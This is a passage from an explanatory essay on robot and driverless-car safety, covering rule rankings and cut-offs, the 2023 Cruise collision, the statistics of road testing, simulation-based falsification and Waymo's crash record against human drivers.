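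*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes a different tie-break, tested in a simulated grid with squares of lava as the hazard. A person one square from the lava was in high danger, and a person two squares away was in low danger. The robot went to whoever was in more danger or, if they were equal, to whichever person its program had considered last. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it lets the robot choose. In the illustrated run, the robot still failed to save one of the two people. In a variant with one person, the robot tried to stop someone whose path ran close to the lava but never into it.

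Formal proof might not catch dithering. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues describe a later robot they built and prove that its decision-making module obeys Asimov's laws. They note that the laws cannot settle a conflict within a single law, such as when two people are in danger. They also say that such a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. A robot that turns back and forth between two people could pass verification, since it has a good reason for every turn.

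A commitment rule works in a strict ranking only if the robot ignores small differences in danger. Suppose a developer puts "keep going towards the person you chose" at the bottom of the ranking. If the robot then estimates that the other person is in very slightly more danger, the top rule makes it switch, and the commitment rule never applies.

### Risks of one in a billion

Small differences cause more trouble when the scores are probabilities. If a planner predicts a single future, several of its paths will often have no predicted collision, so they tie on the top rule and the lower rules can decide between them. If it instead estimates each path's chance of collision, exact ties almost never occur, so the lower rules rarely affect the choice.

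Suppose a care robot estimates a 1.0 in a billion chance of injuring someone over the next few minutes if it stays on its charging dock, and 1.1 in a billion if it fetches a resident's coffee. Avoiding injury outranks fetching coffee, so it stays on the dock. Later comparisons give the same result, so the robot never moves. The problem is worst for machines that have a safe place to stay idle. A car in traffic is a little different, because stopping there may be riskier than driving on.

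Economic models of choice face the same problem. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that a strict ranking has merit where marginal differences don't arise, and notes that people disagree about what counts as marginal. But marginal differences do arise for a robot's planner, which often has to choose among many nearly identical paths.

The usual repair is a fixed cut-off. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules, each with a yes-or-no test. A car breaks the rule on pedestrians and cyclists if it comes within 0.625 metres of one (0.5 metres multiplied by a strictness factor of 1.25). All paths that stay further away tie on that rule, so the car can continue its journey.

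Most of the moral judgement now lies in choosing the cut-off, and the ranking doesn't help with that choice. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a day and its top rule allows any trip with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting a pedestrian. The fleet could hit about 36 people a year without any car breaking the rule. With a cut-off of 1 in a billion, it would hit at most about one person every three years, although pedestrian safety ranks first in both cases.

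A developer might tell the robot to ignore small differences in risk between plans instead of using a fixed line. For example, the robot could take the quicker plan if the risks differ by less than 1 in a billion, and the safer plan otherwise.

| Plan | Risk of injury (per billion) | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 1.0 | 30 seconds |
| Medium | 1.8 | 20 seconds |
| Fast | 2.6 | 10 seconds |

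Medium beats slow, because the risks differ by only 0.8 and medium is quicker. Fast beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats fast, because those risks differ by 1.6. The preferences form a cycle, so there is no best plan. The robot's choice depends on the order in which its software compares the plans, and a robot that keeps reconsidering could switch forever.

*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) presents a more general result by Yew-Kwang Ng about people who overlook differences below a threshold. With one criterion, they can find A as good as B, and B as good as C, but C better than A. With several criteria, their preferences can become fully circular. According to the paper, small changes that people overlook one at a time can also add up to a critical one. In the example above, each step from slow to fast adds a negligible risk, but together the steps more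 than double the risk.

Sorting scores into fixed bands, as Halder and colleagues do, avoids the circle because each plan gets its band without reference to the others. If one band runs from 0 to 2 and the next from 2 to 4, slow and medium tie on risk, medium ranks first because it takes less time, and fast comes last. However, 1.99 and 2.01 fall in different bands, although no robot can estimate risk that finely. This drawback is usually acceptable, since an assessor can at least read a boundary and argue about where it should be. A robot whose estimate hovers around 2 might still switch back and forth, so it also needs a commitment rule.

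### When people want a different order

Even with sensible cut-offs, one order may not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues tested this by comparing their rulebook with human choices. They used Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, each with several feasible paths for a car. People had compared the paths in pairs and picked the one they preferred. For one pair, eight people chose the first path and two chose the second. Chang and colleagues used a statistical model to turn such votes into a consensus for each pair, then checked whether the rulebook's choice matched it.

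The dataset didn't suit four of their 19 rules, those on progress and comfort, so they left them out. They ranked the other groups as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. Safety-critical rules, such as not hitting anyone
2. Road compliance, such as keeping to the correct side
3. Safety-enhancing rules, such as leaving enough clearance
4. Social interpretability, which means moving in ways that other road users can predict
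5. Precautionary measures against foreseeable risks

The rulebook agreed with the consensus on 80.9% of pairs, compared with a median of roughly 84% for individual annotators and 82.3% for a random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the votes. Its designers wrote the ranking without using the votes, yet it matched the consensus almost as often as a typical annotator did. This agreement does not establish safety, however, because a majority can prefer the more dangerous of two paths.

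Chang and colleagues then kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the best order of the other four groups in each scenario, which raised agreement to about 86%. The gain is evidence that context matters, but it overstates what a car could achieve, because the researchers chose each order using the same votes they scored it against. A car on a new street would have to work out which order applies without those votes. A search through every possible order did no better, so reordering cannot remove the remaining disagreement, about 14%, which must have another source, such as inconsistent voters or badly worded rules.

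In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking put clearance above predictability, so it favoured a swerve or a lane change. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. The best order for that scenario therefore put predictability above clearance.

Rewording a rule may be a better repair than changing its rank. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause, much as Censi and colleagues do for collisions. If the clearance rule covered only gaps that the car had closed, the car could hold its course here but still could not squeeze past people on a narrow street. Ranking clearance lower whenever pedestrians are near would weaken the rule in both situations.

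The wording of a rule can matter a good deal even when the order of the rules stays the same. When Chang and colleagues applied the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road only to the car's centre point, instead of its whole body, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. In another variant, they changed how the rulebook classifies a nearby vehicle as in front, to the left or to the right. Only 23 preferences changed, but a different rule became the deciding one in 251 cases. The explanation for the car's choice of path would then be different, often even though the path was the same.

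Chang and colleagues recommend adapting the order to other conditions too. In dense traffic, a car might give more weight to being predictable, and with weak brakes it might rank clearance and precaution higher. Each adaptation adds another ranking to check, and the car must detect the condition to use the right one. If it doesn't detect that its brakes are weak, for example, it will use the ranking for good brakes.

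### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The San Francisco robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian underneath it, a case Koopman and Widen also describe, misread its situation in this way. Its operator, Cruise (2024), commissioned two reports and filed them with a state regulator. One is a law firm's account of how the company dealt with officials, and the other is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose public version has many redactions. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to treat the reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

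The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side, where a pedestrian was walking against the signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
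| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath. |
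| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

After a collision, the software estimated the severity from what the car had hit and where, and used that estimate to decide how the car would stop. The protocol was cautious in one respect, since it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person. The software's failure to keep recognising her as a pedestrian therefore made no difference at this stage.

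Just before impact, the laser sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore tried to stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and moved the car. If either the impact location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

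Exponent found no hardware or software component that had stopped working as designed and could have contributed to the incident. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds as she resisted its motion, not because the software had detected a person. According to Koopman, it could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

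The reports and Koopman disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before impact, and judged that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman considers this enough time, but the pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had no time to detect her. Koopman's criticism of the earlier driving is stronger. The car gained 8 mph while she was in its lane because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its planning didn't account for a collision between them.

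Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a scraped door, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It does not guarantee that the risk is minimal, particularly for someone under the car.

Koopman's main proposed repair is to keep a car still after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. The car should also wait briefly for remote staff to connect. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that designers may have been under pressure to keep cars moving after robotaxis were heavily criticized for blocking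 San Francisco's streets. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

A rule to stay put can block a lane or delay an ambulance, and it would be the wrong rule on a railway crossing. But the car needs much less information to follow it. The car only has to detect that it has hit something, not which side it hit or where the lane ends. The same reasoning applies to other robots. A robot arm that automatically backs away after touching someone could injure them if their sleeve is caught in its gripper.

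### Wrong ranking, wrong wording or wrong perception

Engineers can sort failures like these by first asking whether the robot would have acted well if it had known all the relevant facts. If so, the fault is in perception. If not, they can ask whether reordering the same rules would have been a sensible fix. If so, the ranking is wrong. Otherwise, the fault is in the wording of the rules, a category that includes scores, cut-offs and missing rules.

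The Cruise robotaxi failed mainly because of wrong perception, since its protocol called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision. The protocol's wording contributed by allowing the car to move on the basis of one doubtful estimate. The dithering robot had good information from a laboratory tracking system. Reordering its rules would not have helped, because it lacked a rule about sticking to a choice. The robot on the charging dock also has a wording problem. Ranking coffee above avoiding injury would get it moving, but would make it unacceptable in a care home.

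Of the four cases, only the car among pedestrians had a fault that changing the ranking could sensibly fix, and a better clearance rule might fix it with fewer side effects. Four chosen cases can't show how common each kind of fault is, but they suggest that a developer who reorders the ranking after every failure will often be changing the wrong thing.

Engineers can rarely identify the fault from the outcome alone. A car that drives past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's have done, might rank progress too high, define "stopped" too narrowly or fail to detect the bus's sign. To find out which, engineers have to replay the drive and compare what was there with what the car detected.

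## What can road tests and simulation prove?

Fixing each failure as it turns up doesn't show how many are left. The most direct way to find out is to run the robot for a long time and count what goes wrong. The worst outcomes take especially long to measure, because even human drivers in the United States average about one death per 90 million miles.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance, F, of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, testers need a clean run so long that a car with rate F would manage it only 5% of the time:

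(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so this becomes:

n = −ln(0.05)/F ≈ 3/F

A claim of at most one failure per million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. If one person died during the test, the same kind of calculation would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

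Less serious harms can be measured much faster. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At those rates, the test requires 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months, or 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, which it could drive in one month. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, because the two can have different causes.

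### Safer than a human driver

Driving 275 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes far more driving. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, then over 5 billion miles the fleet would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. Chance could easily raise or lower the fleet's count by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer.

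Even then, the test would often miss the improvement. With 5 billion miles it has a *power* of 50%, which means that a fleet that really is 20% safer would fail to prove it half the time. Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths, all at 95% confidence, are:

| Claim | Power | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people (no deaths in the test) | – | 275 million | 12.5 years |
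| 20% safer than people | 50% | 5 billion | 225 years |
| 20% safer than people | 80% | 11 billion | about 500 years |
| 5% safer than people | 80% | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The human benchmark also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat the old figure might not beat the new one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe before release by test driving it, and recommended pilot schemes and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Waymo's fleet is now much larger than 100 cars, which shortens the times in the table, but most of its miles come from cars already in service.

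### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each mile is independent of the others and carries the same risk. Driving conditions must therefore stay the same, since 275 million miles on dry motorways are weak evidence about safety in a snowy city. The car must also stay the same, but developers keep updating its software, and strictly speaking each update restarts the mile count.

The miles must also be independent of one another. Cars that run identical software can fail together. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city, a hundred cars might make the same mistake within an hour. A hundred cars repeating one easy route can also build up many miles without meeting anything new.

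### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had run into this limit long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would average 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one test unit or 114 years with 10,000 units, and a good estimate would need more than one.

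The two NASA researchers also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In data from six experimental programs, the failure rate fell by a roughly constant factor with each bug removed. If that trend continued, one of the programs would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Making a robot safe by continual testing and repair gets harder over time, because the common faults show up first and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new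 fault, and the only way they saw to become confident that it hadn't was another long run without failure.

They also worked out what a clean run should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

If a care robot has carried coffee for a month without a spill, that record gives it an even chance of getting through the next month without one, and a 1 in 13 chance of getting through the next year. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the robot even odds of running another billion.

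Machines that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software received only one input a day, and a test of each input took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. Testing of this kind might work for some emergency shutdown systems, but a robot moving among people usually has to make several decisions a second.

### Combining miles with other evidence

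Engineers usually have some evidence about a robot's safety before road tests begin. They may have inspected the design, proved properties of parts of it, or run it for years in simulation. Bayesian methods turn this evidence into an initial degree of belief that the robot is safe, then update it as test miles accumulate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious Bayesian method for driverless cars. They ask assessors for a single belief, such as "we are 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers", rather than a complete set of prior probabilities, and then assume the worst about everything the belief leaves open.

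In odds, a 90% belief is 9 to 1 and 95% confidence is 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death have to slightly more than double the odds. In the worst case, the alternative to the very safe car is a car barely more dangerous than a human driver. The very safe car is about 2.1 times as likely as this alternative to complete 69 million miles without a death, which is enough. If the assessors were only 10% sure at the start, the odds would have to rise 171-fold, and the car would need 476 million miles without a death. The classical answer, 275 million miles, lies between the two.

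Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is plausible for a subsystem that stops the car, but less so for one that must first recognise a person. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a strong prior belief needs its own scientific foundation.

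The reduction in required miles also disappears once people die in the test. Zhao and colleagues considered a test with 43 deaths, about as many as Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile case implies. Even with the same 90% initial belief, the car would have to drive 79 billion miles to support the claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

A similar calculation shows how much evidence from one city counts in another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in the first city, and assessors are 99% sure that it will be no more dangerous in the second. It would still need about 19 million clean miles in the second city. If they were only 80% sure, it would need about 170 million, more than the first city required. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

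Poor records can make the results of any of these methods too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records that it failed but not which kind of failure it was, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

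Testing is more practical for some other robots. For a farm or factory vehicle in a restricted area, an acceptable target might be one failure per 1,000 miles. Demonstrating that takes only about 3,000 miles without a failure, or fewer than 1,000 with a strong prior belief that the vehicle meets the target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests that testing the complete system may be feasible where engineers can automate the tests or trust a simulation. A household robot may meet neither condition, because homes vary widely and people behave unpredictably in them.

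### Searching for failures in simulation

Since ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, developers also use simulators to look for trouble deliberately. *Falsification* is a search for situations in which a system breaks its specification. It usually repeats four steps:

1. **Describe a scenario.** Engineers write a short program that sets out the road, the road users and how each behaves, and leave some quantities as ranges. In one example written in Scenic, a programming language for this purpose, two cars approach a four-way junction. The other car's speed can be anything from 7 to 10 m/s, and the tested car brakes when something comes within a distance of between 10 and 20 metres.
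2. **Sample the parameters.** The software picks a value from each range, and the simulator plays out the result.
3. **Score the run.** The software measures how badly the car broke each rule. A good score also separates a narrow escape from an easy pass. If the required gap is 2 metres, a run with a gap of 2.1 metres is closer to failure than one with 5.
4. **Steer the search.** The software uses the scores to choose the next values, returning to ranges that gave bad results while still trying some it has hardly explored.

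A search like this can find absurd failures, such as a crash that happens only if four drivers swerve at once. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, is designed to find more likely ones. It chooses disturbances one moment at a time, such as a sensor error followed by a pedestrian's sudden step, and improves its choices through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It rewards the search for reaching a failure and penalises it for every unlikely disturbance along the way. This gives an estimate of the most likely route to a failure, which is usually the one most worth fixing.

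The same idea could apply to robots in general. The University of York's *2.1 System-level verification* describes a proposed test that searches for human movements that would cause a catastrophic accident and measures how much they differ from safe movements. A robot gets a poor rating if a small change in how someone walks past it turns a safe encounter into a collision. The guidance argues that developers can easily tune a robot to pass a fixed set of tests, such as dragging a mannequin along a known path, but acknowledges that the proposed method is in its infancy.

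### The ScenicRules experiment

Chang and colleagues used falsification to test two simulated driving agents against their rulebook. One was a simple planner that followed a given path, and the other was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning.

They built 200 common scenarios, half with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well. There were thousands of possible layouts, so they chose a sample in which every omitted layout differed from a chosen one in at most two features. They also built 27 near-accident scenarios from collision reports that companies had filed in California, using a language model to turn summaries of the reports into Scenic programs. Each agent drove every scenario 30 times with different parameters, at about 20 seconds a run. The share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule was:

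| Scenarios | Path-following planner | Learned agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% |

These rates count every run in which the agent broke any rule, including those on lane position and comfort, so they are not crash rates. In the common scenarios, the average error value was 0.12 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule. Because that measure gives collisions the most weight, the low averages suggest that most runs broke only lesser rules. The software also searched for violations, and the frequency of the scenarios did not match that on real roads. Both agents were basic research models, so the results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

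The experiment was more useful for showing how the agents failed. In one scenario, the tested car went straight through a junction while an oncoming car turned left across its path. With some parameters the tested car hit the other vehicle, and with others it swerved out of its lane and off the road. An engineer who had seen only the collision might have made the car swerve more readily, which could have made it leave the road more often.

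### From failures to a failure rate

To estimate risk from failures, developers need to know how often each situation arises. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) multiply the chance that the car fails in each type of scenario by that type's share of real driving, then add the results to get the overall chance of failure. A car that fails in 10% of encounters with loose horses may be safer than one that fails in 0.1% of left turns, because left turns are much more common.

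For the same reason, finding more bugs doesn't always make a car safer. Suppose testers divide their simulated runs equally among 100 types of scenario, and only one type has a bug. If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, it gets 1% of the simulated runs, ten times its share on the road, so simulation will probably find the bug sooner. If it makes up 20% of real driving, its share of road testing is 20 times its share of the simulated runs. The 2025 paper concludes that neither method is always better.

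*Importance sampling* lets testers concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate how often crashes happen in ordinary driving. They make rare events common in the simulator, then give each crash less weight to compensate. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on one trip in two. Each crash after a cut-in counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips produce ten such crashes, the estimated rate is 10 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or two such crashes per million trips.

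In real traffic, it is hard to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make this choice. The surrounding vehicles mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them made a hostile move. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of making the tested car crash, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gave the network nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in that task.

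They first tested the method on a simulated two-lane motorway, in trips of 400 metres. To estimate the crash rate to a set precision, ordinary simulation needed about 190 million trips and the new method about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. They checked the result by running 234 million ordinary trips and 3.15 million with the new method. The tested car crashed on about one in 310 of the new method's trips and one in 6.3 million ordinary trips, but the two estimates of the crash rate agreed after weighting. They also compared the kinds of crash, the speeds at impact and the near misses.

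The method worked about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation on a second driving model without retraining. The researchers then drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, and they report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across the simulations and track tests. If a 2,100-fold reduction applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, it would cut them to about 130,000. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the technique could also help validate medical robots and aircraft. But the technique depends on good data about how people normally behave, and developers have far more of that data for motorways than for kitchens.

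### The gap between simulation and reality

Feng and colleagues' brute-force check showed that the accelerated simulation gave the same answer as the ordinary one, but not that either matched real traffic. If drivers in the recorded data never did something, the simulated drivers may never do it either, and no weighting can correct for an event the simulator leaves out.

Researchers have measured this gap by comparing individual simulated images or sensor readings with real ones, comparing how the robot responds to each, or comparing whole datasets. Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the estimates of risk directly. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is probably within a chosen distance of the rate estimated from real tests.

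They illustrate this with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25%. The testers want to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The simulator meets the 95% target only after engineers improve it, which raises its near-miss rate to 2.9%.

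The test works for near misses because they are fairly common. It is much weaker for deaths, since a few hundred real scenarios will almost certainly include none. A simulator that also produces none would appear to match, even if it badly underestimated the danger. The two rates can also be similar when the failures are different. A simulated car might brake too late for cyclists while the real one brakes too late for parked lorries, and both might have near misses in 3% of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics as well as matching statistics.

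They also point out that a hazard the simulator misses could kill someone, whereas a failure that occurs only in simulation wastes some engineering time.

Engineers can check a failure found in simulation by recreating it on a test track with a dummy or a foam car. If the real car fails too, the fault is real, however crude the simulator was. If it doesn't, the simulator is flawed. A search that finds no failures gives engineers nothing to recreate. The car may be safe, or the search may have been too short or covered the wrong scenarios.

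By the formula for road miles, ten thousand simulated runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, but only if the runs were an accurate random sample of real driving. They also give no information about events that the simulator cannot produce. For example, if no simulated pedestrian can end up underneath a car, no number of runs will show whether the car would pull over with someone trapped there.

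## What has the record of driverless taxis shown?

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for researchers to measure how often they injure people, but not yet how often they kill people. Nearly all the usable evidence comes from Waymo, because American companies must report their robotaxis' crashes but not their mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data.

### Waymo's figures

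By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In the latest figures on its safety data hub as of late November, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (roughly 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). The counts include crashes that other people caused.

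It is difficult to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi's record is like that of one driver, so comparing it with crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

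Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes. Waymo reports even light contact, but NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. Waymo therefore counts every 68 injury crashes in the police records as 100, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on it. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious-injury crashes or for crashes that set off an airbag.

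The last adjustment is for location, which matters a great deal in San Francisco. Crashes are more common in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas its cars use most.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported human crashes by removing robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than by adding the missing human crashes.

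The study began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped two with no usable description and those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. 159 crashes met this test, and 64 of them involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

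Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Judging individual crashes was subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. They also took their mileage figures from Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent of the company.

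Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, when human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

Comparing the human injury rates in the two sources is a more useful check. All the figures below give the number of vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, and the fourth column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

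| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Benchmark without the correction | IIHS's human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the last two columns nearly match, which is reassuring, but in San Francisco they differ by a factor of more than three. The institute averaged over a whole urban area that includes Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's method is better suited to estimating how human drivers would have done on the same streets, but it also makes the company look much better. Compared with the institute's San Francisco rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer injury crashes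 instead of 90%, which is still a large reduction.

### Is the comparison fair?

Journalists who covered the IIHS study raised several objections. Hughes (2026) complained in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree, and say their own method of reading every description is unsustainable as fleets grow.

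Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, questioned comparing robotaxis with the average human driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is a good benchmark for judging whether robotaxis have reduced injuries so far, but the comparison doesn't establish that they drive as well as a careful person, which is closer to the "competent human" of the new UN rules.

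Human drivers also have older cars, on average, with fewer safety features. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also notes that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down by 82% too, so empty seats can't account for most of the improvement.

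The objection about roads is harder to answer. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this difference. Both comparisons also leave out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and still considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse.

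Raw totals can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

### Why 271 million miles doesn't pass the 275-million-mile test

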